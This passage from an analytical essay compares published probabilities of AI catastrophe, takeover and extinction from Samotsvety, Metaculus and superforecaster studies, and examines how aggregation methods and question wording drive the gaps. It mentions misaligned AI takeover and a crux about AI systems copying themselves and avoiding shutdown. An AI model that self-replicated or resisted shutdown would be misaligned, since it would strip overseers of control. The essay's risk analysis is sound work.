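Another forecaster started from Metaculus forecasts. The Metaculus crowd gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and expected half of such catastrophes to come by 2035. That implies about a 2.5% chance over roughly the same decade for an event far worse than the one Samotsvety was forecasting. The crowd also gave a 25% chance that AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032. The chance of a million deaths should fall between the two figures. This is a sensible way to bound the answer, but it makes that member's forecast partly a copy of the crowd's.

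A third member's view moved between 0.2% and 20%, and the member joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric average, which would be 2%. The ordinary average would be about 10%. Both 2% and 10% are among the six published answers, so it isn't clear which, if either, is theirs.

The exercise took less work than the weekly meetings of 2022. In the comments on the forum copy, *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, someone (presumably Sempere, who wrote up the exercise) told a reader that it was "pretty casual" and that it was easy to imagine a version with ten or a hundred times more effort.

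Neither Samotsvety nor Sentinel seems to have published a newer estimate of AI catastrophe, so the takeover estimate that people still quote as Samotsvety's is four years old. Sentinel recruited its forecasting team from Samotsvety's best forecasters, but its regular forecasts are mostly about the near future. In April, Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance of a cyberattack or hacking campaign causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with answers from 5% to 25%. The issue had no figure for takeover or extinction.

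### How six answers became one number

The team combined its forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the *n*th root of the product of all *n* forecasters' odds, and converts the result *O* back into a probability, *O*/(1 + *O*).

Samotsvety's six published answers on AI in 2024 were 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 9.7%, which Samotsvety rounded to 10% in its summary table. The entry for AI describes the method as a geometric mean of probabilities, but that would give 8.7%, so the team must have used odds.

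The ordinary mean of the same answers is 17.3%. In 2022, Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers before taking the geometric mean of odds. That method gives 11.0% for the 2024 answers. The table shows how the result of each method would change if one of the extreme forecasters had given a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Published answers | If the 1% were 0.1% | If the 40% were 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
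| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary mean | 17.3% | 17.2% | 24.0% |
| Drop highest and lowest, then geometric mean of odds | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The ordinary mean barely changes when a forecast moves from 1% to 0.1%, but one very worried forecaster can raise it a lot. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to forecasts near zero. It treats a move from 1% to 0.1% as equal in size to a move from 10% to 53%, so one extremely confident sceptic can drag the result down. It is just as sensitive to forecasts near 100%. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts protects the result from a typing error or a misread question, but it also discards the forecast of an outlier who knows something the others don't. It removes two forecasts out of eleven, or two out of six.

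The argument for using odds is that forecasters get the same result whether they update on new evidence before or after combining their answers. If the evidence should multiply everyone's odds by a factor *k*, the combined odds are multiplied by *k* in either case, which is not true of the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean suits a reader who believes that one of the six forecasters has the right probability but has no idea which one. That reader should give each forecaster a one-in-six chance of being right, which produces 17.3%. The choice depends on whether the forecasters hold pieces of a shared body of evidence or rival theories about the world, and for AI risk it is far from clear which description is better.

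The choice between the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of odds makes little difference when forecasters roughly agree. The eight estimates of AGI by 2030 ran from 20% to 40%, and the ordinary mean was 31% against 30% for the geometric mean of odds. The choice matters on questions about disaster, where the answers differ by a factor of thirty or more.

Dropping the highest and lowest answers doesn't explain why the 2022 figures were so high. If the published ranges cover all eleven answers, putting those two back would raise the takeover aggregate from 25% to about 27% and the 38% figure to about 42%. Nobody outside the team can work out the ordinary means, because Samotsvety published only the aggregates and the ranges.

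### Whether there is a team view

The six forecasters' answers in 2024 were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. A group estimate of 10% is close to one member's view but is off by a factor of at least 3.5 for four of the others.

On ordinary questions, a wide spread of forecasts wouldn't matter much, because averaging removes part of the individual errors. That could also be true here if the spread is mostly noise, and some evidence suggests it is. One member's own estimate moved over a hundredfold range. Lifland gave 35% for takeover but said that further reflection could take him anywhere from 10% to 90%, and Carlsmith has written that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. If individuals are this uncertain, pooling their answers is a reasonable way to reduce the noise. Lifland also told a reader that wide ranges are common on questions this hard, and that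 a narrow one might have made him worry that members were copying each other.

But he added that large differences can come from deep disagreements in intuition that are very hard to resolve. In that case averaging doesn't remove errors, and the result depends mainly on how many people with each view took part. With only six answers, two more forecasters at 1% would have lowered the 2024 figure from 9.7% to 5.6%, and two more at 40% would have raised it to 14.5%. The 2022 survey has the same weakness. The five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined gave a lower combined figure for takeover, 14%.

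The individual answers are more useful than the aggregate for the argument from skill, because they show that a team with an excellent short-range record includes both people who think an AI disaster is likely and people who think it is very unlikely. The members' GJ Open scores are public, but apart from Lifland's 35%, their AI forecasts are anonymous, so nobody outside the team can check whether the members with the best scores tend to give higher or lower probabilities.

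## What do Metaculus forecasts imply about AI catastrophe?

Metaculus has no single figure for AI catastrophe. In August 2025 its forecasts implied about a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and about a 2% chance that it would cause the deaths of at least 95%. Ten months earlier, the second figure had been 7.5%. Forecasts on other Metaculus questions have ranged from 1% to 50%, because the questions use different definitions and different people answer them.

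### How the site combines forecasts

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Anyone can register and forecast without staking money, and users can change or withdraw a forecast until the question closes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, yes-or-no questions accept only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so nobody there could enter the 0.004% that the 2022 tournament's participants gave to extinction from natural causes.

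People usually quote the community prediction, which is the median of users' current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones and bots left out by default. In an example on Metaculus's help page, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the middle forecaster withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%, halfway between the other two, although neither has changed their mind. On a question with hundreds of forecasters, one departure hardly matters unless the forecasts are split into groups with few in between.

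Until November 2024, the site also produced a "Metaculus prediction" using a statistical model that gave more weight to users with better track records and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence. The community prediction was public, but on open questions users had to reach a certain level and spend points to see the Metaculus prediction.

### The record on settled questions

After reaching the 99.5th percentile in Alexander's 2023 contest, the community prediction reached the 97.7th in 2024, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. The same essay reports that when the crowd gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time, and that its forecasts of the 2022 US midterm elections beat both FiveThirtyEight and real-money prediction markets. The essay promotes the company's services, so it lists successes. But Alexander ran the contest, and two results this strong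 in a row are unlikely to be luck.

The crowd's average accuracy depends on when its forecasts are scored. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gave it a Brier score of 0.126 in March 2023, counting forecasts over the whole time each question was open. A reader who checked the site got 0.092, probably by using the default setting, which scores only the forecast standing at resolution, when the answer is often nearly obvious.

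Forecasts made long before resolution are more relevant to questions about 2100. The table shows average Brier scores at different lengths of time before resolution, calculated when 46 AI questions had resolved.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Community | Weighted | AI questions | Community | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
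| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | – | – | – |

On AI questions, the community's forecasts six months or a year ahead did about as well as always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. The weighted forecast did much better, although 13 or 21 questions are too few to say by how much. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports scores of 0.107 for the weighted forecast and 0.108 for the community. The weighting seems to help mainly on forecasts made early and on AI.

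Metaculus later examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reports a Brier score of 0.207 for the community's forecasts, 17% lower than the score for answering 50% every time. Picking probabilities at random would score about 0.33. The analysis found no clear sign of miscalibration, but a fair amount could go undetected with only 64 questions.

AI questions may be harder than most, so the gap between 0.207 and 0.126 does not prove that the crowd is less skilled on AI. But a reader who trusts Metaculus on AI because it predicts elections well is relying on a much stronger record than the one it has on AI.

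### Three forecasts multiplied together

The usual Metaculus figure for AI catastrophe isn't the answer to any one question. A user called Tamay, in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, broke the problem into steps, starting in October 2018. Forecasters estimate:

1. the chance that the human population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100
2. the chance that AI will be the cause, if such a fall happens
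3. the chance that the fall will reach 95% within 25 years, if AI is the cause

Multiplying the first two forecasts together gives the chance of an AI catastrophe, with nearly the same threshold as in the tournament. Multiplying that by the third gives the chance of what Tamay calls near extinction. A 95% fall in a world population of about eight billion would leave about 400 million people alive.

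On about 10 October 2024 the three community predictions were 30%, 37% and 68%, so the implied chance of near extinction from AI was

0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

The table gives this product at later dates as well.

| Date | 10% fall by 2100 | AI is the cause | Fall reaches 95% | AI catastrophe | AI near extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
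| Around December 2024 | 35% | 30% | 45% | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

The December row combines Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) with Metaculus' figures for AI as the cause and for a 95% fall. The early 2025 row comes from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares forecasts on Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. For August, the 35% and 22% are from Tamay (2018), and the 28% is from Metaculus.

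The chance of an AI catastrophe stayed between about 10% and 13%, while the chance of near extinction fell by more than two thirds. If forecasters changed their minds at all, it was mainly about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. In October 2024, when 226 people had answered the question about a 95% fall, the community prediction was 68%. It was 57% when 230 had answered and 45% when 241 had. With the other two forecasts held at their October values, those drops would have cut the chance of near extinction from 7.5% to 6.3% and then to 5.0%.

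The four new forecasters alone can't explain the drop from 68% to 57%. The mean forecast fell from 60% to 55.5% over the same interval, but an unweighted mean would still have been 59% if all four had answered 0%. So either some earlier forecasters revised their answers, or the extra weight on recent forecasts let a handful of people strongly influence the result. Either way, a small number of people moved a figure that readers may take for the settled view of a large crowd.

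The forecasts also varied widely. At the end of 2024, the middle half ran from 13% to 86% for a 95% fall, and from 10% to 67% for AI as the cause. With forecasts this spread out, the median may fall between optimists and pessimists, where there are few forecasts, and a few new ones can shift it a long way.

The newest published value that differs from these is higher again, at 30% for a 95% fall. It comes from a June 2026 list of Metaculus questions and is based on 329 forecasters, though the forecast may be somewhat older than the list. The other two forecasts stood at 35% and 27% in November 2025. Multiplying those two implies about a 9.5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and including the 30% forecast implies a 2.8% chance of near extinction.

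### What multiplying medians leaves out

Multiplying the three forecasts is correct if one person made them all. Here each number is the median of a different crowd, so the product may not match anyone's opinion. Suppose three people answer every question as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% fall | AI is the cause | Fall reaches 95% | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
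| Ben | 30% | 10% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Carla | 60% | 37% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Median | 30% | 37% | 50% | |

The medians multiply to 5.6%, which is higher than any of the three forecasters' own figures. Other patterns of answers would make the product too low or about right. Nobody can tell which pattern applies without matching each user's answers across the questions.

Around the end of 2024, 384 people had forecast whether AI would be the cause if a catastrophe happened, but only 241 had forecast how severe an AI catastrophe would be. If people who worry about AI were more likely to answer the severity question, the product of the forecasts would be too high. Forecasters also have less reason to answer the conditional questions carefully, because if no catastrophe happens, nobody will learn whether AI would have caused one.

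### The weighted version

Tamay also published the series using the weighted forecasts, which had the better record on AI questions. As of June 2022, Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gave AI a 3.06% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1.56% chance of causing near extinction. By 24 September 2023, the figures had risen to 6.16% and 3.39%.

Both sets of figures imply that a little over half of AI catastrophes would reach near extinction (51% in 2022 and 55% in 2023), so the doubling came almost entirely from a higher chance of an AI catastrophe. ChatGPT's release during those 15 months may have influenced forecasters, but the aggregate figures don't reveal why anyone changed their answer.

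The text beneath the 2023 table gives a total risk from all causes of about 17% for catastrophe and about 1.9% for near extinction, assuming that the risks are independent. Both totals are out of date. The 1.9% can't be right for 2023, since the figure for AI alone is 3.39%. Combining the 2023 figures gives 12.2% for catastrophe and 3.7% for near extinction. The same calculation with the June 2022 figures gives 9.3% and 1.9%, so the near-extinction total was apparently left over from 2022. The 17% matches neither table and is probably older still, since an earlier version of the post had nuclear war at 4.18%, compared with 1.87% in June 2022.

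Another outdated sentence describes AI as at least five times as likely to cause near extinction as all other risks combined. That was true in June 2022, but by September 2023 the ratio was more than twelve to one.

In October 2024 the community medians implied an 11.1% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 7.5% chance of near extinction, roughly twice the weighted figures from 13 months before. Part of the difference may be a change of opinion over that year. The rest would come from users with better track records, or the model's corrections, lowering the weighted figures. The Samotsvety member who took a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe from Metaculus in October 2024 may have been using the weighted version, since the community's figure was then about twice as high.

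### Questions that forecast extinction directly

Metaculus also has questions whose answers need no multiplication. These were the values in autumn 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | 1% | 1,800 | Mid-October |
| AI causes the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 | October |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% | 142 | Late October |
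| Humans go extinct within 20 years of falling below 400 million | 22% | 44 | Mid-October |

The question with by far the largest crowd is jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* At first sight its 1% conflicts with the 7.5% from the Ragnarök series, and people sometimes cite the two together as proof that the site contradicts itself. Most of the gap comes from the threshold. A 95% fall leaves 400 million people, and the question about a population below 400 million gives a 22% chance that extinction would follow. Applying that to the 2.2% from August 2025 gives

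0.022 × 0.22 = 0.005,

or about 0.5%, which fits easily under 1% for extinction from all causes. The 7.5% from October 2024 would have given 1.7%, so the two answers would have been harder to reconcile then, unless people also gave a lower chance that a 95% fall would end in extinction.

The forecast for a population below 5,000 is harder to reconcile with the other forecasts. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the tournament's threshold for extinction. Its 2% is almost as high as the 2.2% for a 95% fall, which would mean that nearly every AI disaster that killed 95% of people would go on to kill almost everyone. But the forecast for a population below 400 million puts the chance of that at only about one in five.

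Different definitions of an AI cause explain some of this. The question about 5,000 survivors counts any event that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the year before it. The Ragnarök series counts only catastrophes that result principally from the deployment of AI systems. A pathogen that terrorists designed with AI might count only under the broader definition. The two questions also had different groups of forecasters, of only 76 and 44 people.

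A 2% chance that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people also looks inconsistent with a 1% chance of extinction from any cause, because a population that small would probably die out. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites an analysis of many species in which the median minimum population needed for long-term survival was 4,169. But the site rounds its figures, showing 1.4% as 1% and 1.5% as 2%, so the difference could be tiny. There is also an argument on the site that the best strategy on extinction questions is to answer low, because nobody would be left to score a "yes". This could have pulled the 1% down.

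### A real contradiction

The clearest incoherence was in early 2025 and concerned the question by will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* The community prediction was then 7%, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, and forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold gave about a 50% chance or higher that AGI would arrive before 2030. Together these imply at least

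0.50 × 0.07 = 0.035,

a 3.5% chance that humans would be extinct by the mid-2030s. But the question about AI pushing the population below 5,000 by 2100 stood at 2%. Extinction before 2035 would almost certainly mean that AI had done it, and a later deadline can only raise the probability. Rounding doesn't rescue these numbers and neither do the thresholds, because an extinct population is also below 5,000. A single person who held all three views would be contradicting themselves. On Metaculus, the likelier explanation is that different people answered the questions.

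By late October 2025 the 7% had dropped to 2% and the contradiction had largely gone. This is only weak reassurance, because the forecast had moved from 1% to 7% and back to 2% within about a year. In October 2024, the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%, from 70 forecasters. The question about 5,000 survivors had an even larger gap in its early months, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1% from 44 forecasters.

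If the figures were unweighted, half of the 44 forecasters answered 1% or less, and the other half must have averaged at least 37% to bring the mean up to 19.1%. So despite the 1% median, the crowd was split between many people who thought AI extinction very unlikely and a large minority who thought it quite likely. The median fell among the sceptics, but a few more worried forecasters could have moved it a long way.

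### Existential risk and the date of AGI

The highest figures on Metaculus are for existential risk, which covers more than extinction. The question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) had these values in November 2025.

| If AGI arrives in | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

Metaculus forecasters apparently believe that an early arrival of AGI would leave less time to make AI safe. In early 2025, they gave a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in 2025–2029. Combined with a 50% chance of AGI before 2030, this implies at least a 25% existential risk from AI, not counting the risk if AGI arrives later. Samotsvety also gave 25%, but for misaligned takeover, a different outcome.

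The AI catastrophe figure from the same period was 13.2%. Both numbers could be right if, in about half of existential catastrophes, AI takes permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity within five years. The people who answered the question about AGI's arrival may also have been more worried than those who answered the Ragnarök series. The definition of AGI complicates the comparison too, because the arrival question resolves when a system passes a fixed set of tests, which it could do without being what most people mean by AGI.

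## How far apart are these estimates from the superforecasters' once the questions are matched?

Forecasts of AI disasters often appear side by side as if they answered the same question. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) has a typical pair. In 2023 nine "expert forecasters" gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she takes the scatter as a sign that forecasters are clueless. Some of the scatter, though, comes from differences between the questions. The nine forecasters' question covered an extra century and included disasters short of extinction, such as one that killed five billion people.

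Two later studies by the Forecasting Research Institute allow closer comparisons. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had a group made up mostly of superforecasters debate existential catastrophe with people who were much more worried. In 2026 the Institute asked superforecasters about AI catastrophe again, in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

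The table lists the main estimates with the details that affect a comparison.

| Forecasters | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | How combined | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, tournament | Oct 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | none | median | 0.38% |
| The same 88 | Oct 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | none | median | 2.13% |
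| Samotsvety, 11 members | Sept 2022 | misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | no other catastrophe before APS-AI | geometric mean of odds, without highest and lowest | 25% |
| Samotsvety, 11 members | Sept 2022 | existential catastrophe from AI | none | AGI by 2070 | as above | 38% |
| Samotsvety, 6 answers | Oct 2024 | AI kills over a million people in one year | 2034 | none | geometric mean of odds | 10% |
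| Metaculus, hundreds of users | Aug 2025 | AI catastrophe (10% fall in population) | 2100 | none | product of two medians | 9.8% |
| Metaculus, 76 users | Oct 2025 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | none | median | 2% |
| Nine forecasters | 2023 | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 | – | – | 30.5% |
| 11 sceptics, 9 of them superforecasters | May 2023 | extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | 2100 | none | median | 0.12% |
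| 11 concerned experts | May 2023 | as above | 2100 | none | median | 20% |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | none | median | 2.4% |

Samotsvety's 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but no two of these rows agree on every detail except those from the same study.

### Where the questions nearly match

Metaculus is the easiest to compare, because its users have answered questions with almost the same thresholds as the tournament's.

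| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Metaculus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, in 2022 | 2.13% | 3.06% (weighted) | 1.4 |
| AI catastrophe, most recent | 2.4% (2026) | 9.5% (community, Nov 2025) | 4.0 |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% (2022) | 2% (2025) | 5.3 |

In the year of the tournament, Metaculus users and the superforecasters almost agreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they may also have agreed about extinction. The weighted Metaculus forecast that year gave a 1.56% chance that AI would cut the population by 95%. In 2025, Metaculus users thought such a fall would end in extinction about 22% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 0.34%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the match is partly luck because only 44 people had answered the question behind the 22%.

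The gap opened later, when the Metaculus figure rose and the superforecasters' barely moved. Part of the increase in the ratio comes from a change of method, because Metaculus stopped producing the weighted forecast in 2024 and the community's figure tends to be higher. But the weighted forecast had already doubled to 6.16% by September 2023, nearly three times the tournament figure. The rule that Metaculus users can't enter anything below 0.1% doesn't explain the gap, because allowing lower answers wouldn't change a median of 2%.

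A ratio of four or five is about the same as the ratio between the superforecasters and the tournament's AI experts, who gave AI catastrophe 12%. The disagreement is real, but much smaller than people suggest when they compare the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction with a figure for existential risk.

### From takeover to extinction

Samotsvety's forecasters never gave a figure for extinction, so the comparison has to go through the chance that a takeover leads to one. AI could also cause extinction without a takeover. So

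P(extinction from AI) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover) + P(extinction from AI without takeover).

If Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both right, the chance of extinction given a takeover can be at most

0.0038 / 0.25 = 0.015,

or about 1.5%. Starting from the 14% that the five members outside effective altruism gave, it can be at most 2.7%. In other words, AI systems that seized control of the world would have to spare the human species at least 97 times out of 100, at least until 2100.

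Tournament participants who gave low probabilities of extinction wrote that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. These arguments would hold even if an AI had already taken over. A takeover late in the century might also not cause extinction until after 2100. That delay can't explain much in Samotsvety's case, though, because the team gave a 63% chance of AGI by 2050, at least fifty years before the century ends.

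However, the usual reason to fear a misaligned AI is that its goals would leave no room for human welfare. Such an AI would want land, energy and materials that people need to stay alive, and it might see people as a threat to its control. Someone who thinks takeover is likely for this reason should expect a sizable share of takeovers to be lethal.

The superforecasters' own answers provide a rough check. Their median for extinction, 0.38%, is 18% of their median for catastrophe, 2.13%. Dividing medians is only approximate, but they seem to have thought that between one in five and one in six AI catastrophes would leave almost nobody alive. If the same proportion applied to takeovers that killed at least a tenth of humanity, an extinction rate of 1.5% across all takeovers would mean that no more than about one in twelve was that deadly, which would be surprisingly few.

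A less extreme assumption is that half of takeovers are this deadly. The Metaculus forecasts of early 2025 implied roughly that. Then about 9% of takeovers would end in extinction, and Samotsvety's 25% would correspond to

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.022,

a 2.2% chance of extinction, six times the superforecasters' figure. Starting from 14%, the result is 1.3%, about three times their figure. Nobody at Samotsvety endorsed these assumptions, and a different guess about how deadly takeovers are would change the answer in proportion. But they suggest that most of the 66-fold ratio comes from comparing takeover with extinction, and that a smaller disagreement remains when the outcomes are the same.

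The Samotsvety member who gave takeover only a 3% chance needn't have disagreed with the typical superforecaster. That member could accept the superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction by believing that at most 13% of takeovers would end in extinction, which is reasonable. The member who gave takeover 91.5% would have to believe that at most 0.4% of takeovers would end in extinction, or else that the superforecasters are badly wrong.

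### What sceptical superforecasters gave for a wider outcome

A direct test would be to ask superforecasters about takeover, but the tournament's questions covered only extinction and catastrophe.

The 2023 study came closer. Rosenberg and his co-authors ran it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven concerned participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in the wider effective altruism community recommended the concerned group. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing, online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

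| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group started with the same estimate as Samotsvety. Its median fell by five percentage points, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

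The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, put the probability of existential catastrophe close to one in a thousand, but the definition was much narrower than the phrase suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that for at least a million years either the world population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars. An AI that took permanent control of a world with eight billion people and a booming economy would not qualify. One reader who expected AI takeover estimated that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they had in mind would fit this definition. If the sceptics had thought the same, their figure for the wider outcome would still have been only about 0.5%.

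The sceptics weren't typical superforecasters either, so their 0.12% doesn't represent what superforecasters in general think about existential catastrophe. The researchers chose them because they disagreed strongly with the concerned group. Their estimate was lower than the tournament's 0.38% even though their question covered a wider outcome, so they were probably more sceptical than the median superforecaster.

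Participants also answered a much broader question, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major decline in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The two groups nearly agreed that AI probably would not cause one of these outcomes but easily could, and they disagreed mainly about timing. Asked for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

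This supports the idea that definitions matter, but less strongly than the near-match of 30% and 40% suggests. The sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years. If they had spread it exactly evenly, the part before 2100 would be

0.30 × 77 / 1,000 = 0.023,

or 2.3%. Since most of them didn't expect AI to take over from humans for centuries, the true share is probably smaller. So even for a broad set of terrible outcomes, these sceptics would have given perhaps 1% or 2% by 2100, when Samotsvety gave 25% for takeover alone. The wider definition raises the sceptics' figure ten- or twentyfold and still leaves a gap of a factor of ten or more. A takeover that left people numerous and happy wouldn't count in the thousand-year question, but few of the people who fear misaligned AI expect one.

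### Why the two sides stayed apart

The researchers checked several explanations for the gap. Lack of effort was unlikely, given the hours participants spent on the project. Participants also understood the opposing arguments well enough to summarise them, both during the project and in surveys afterwards.

Different expectations about how soon AI would match human thinking didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Some sceptics added that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed human ability, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how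 hard it would be for even a very capable AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction improbable. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. A commenter on the summary objected that this is a general difference in outlook only if the concerned group reasons that way about other subjects too, and that it may be special pleading if the group does so only about AI. Another replied that people who predict a break with history have to explain it step by step, whereas their opponents can point out that nothing like it has happened before.

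Participants spent much of the project looking for cruxes, questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' median members. They said this was partly inevitable, because if a single question could resolve a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

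The two groups also wanted different types of evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, while the sceptics' were about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Most sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of the dangers would change their minds.

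### The assumed date of advanced AI

The 2022 superforecasters' views on AI progress differed from Samotsvety's. They gave about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would say by 2050 that AGI existed. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts their predictions about computing costs into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI. The model gave earlier dates than the superforecasters did when asked directly. One superforecaster who took part guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century.

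Assuming that AGI arrives can remove much of this difference. A closing survey asked the tournament's participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI or transformative AI came by 2070. The median superforecaster's answer was 1%, a little over four times the 0.225% given without that assumption. The 0.225% is itself lower than the tournament's 0.38%, which shows how much such numbers can vary between surveys of roughly the same people.

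Assuming AGI by 2070, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, of any kind and with no deadline. For that and the superforecasters' 1% both to be right, fewer than 3% of existential catastrophes from AI could end in extinction by 2100. That is hardly easier to believe than the 1.5% needed without the assumption. The superforecasters' doubts about early AGI lowered their estimate, but it is still far below Samotsvety's when AGI by 2070 is assumed.

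### The spread among superforecasters

The superforecasters also disagreed widely among themselves, which a single median doesn't show. On extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer from the 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some participants answered exactly zero. Half of the superforecasters answered 0.38% or less, and many answers within that half differed by factors of thousands. Answers to the same question from 29 AI experts ranged more narrowly, mostly from one in a thousand to near certainty. The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's views had a lower median, 0.088%.

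One participant, possibly the superforecaster who had started the tournament at 21.9% for 2030, later wrote that they had put extinction from AI at 22%, were unmoved by the results, and would now give a figure in the thirties. They suspected that many others had seen the 10% from Toby Ord's book and a similar estimate from Joe Carlsmith in the background material, taken these as the "doomer" position, and not wanted to go above them. The same material could also have raised sceptics' estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and a participant with no firm view might have felt that 0.001% was too far from the rest.

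Even with this much disagreement, the median was fairly stable. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval for extinction from all causes had an upper end only about twice its lower end. The interval shows how much the median would probably change with a different sample of similar people. That depends on how tightly the answers cluster around the middle, not on how extreme the others are, and forecasters tend to round their answers, which produces such clusters. A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that individual superforecasters were confident or that they agreed.

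Using a median also affects the comparison with Samotsvety. Samotsvety used a geometric mean of odds, which is zero if any answer is zero. Dropping the lowest answer, as the team did in 2022, wouldn't help if more than one superforecaster had answered zero. Applying Samotsvety's method to the superforecasters would therefore have made the gap wider, or even infinite. An ordinary mean would have narrowed it, since one superforecaster at 22% adds 0.25 percentage points to the mean of 88 answers, which is two-thirds of the median. Neither change would make a typical superforecaster agree with a typical member of Samotsvety, but a few superforecasters did fear AI as much as Samotsvety's members, even in 2022.

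### Odds and percentages

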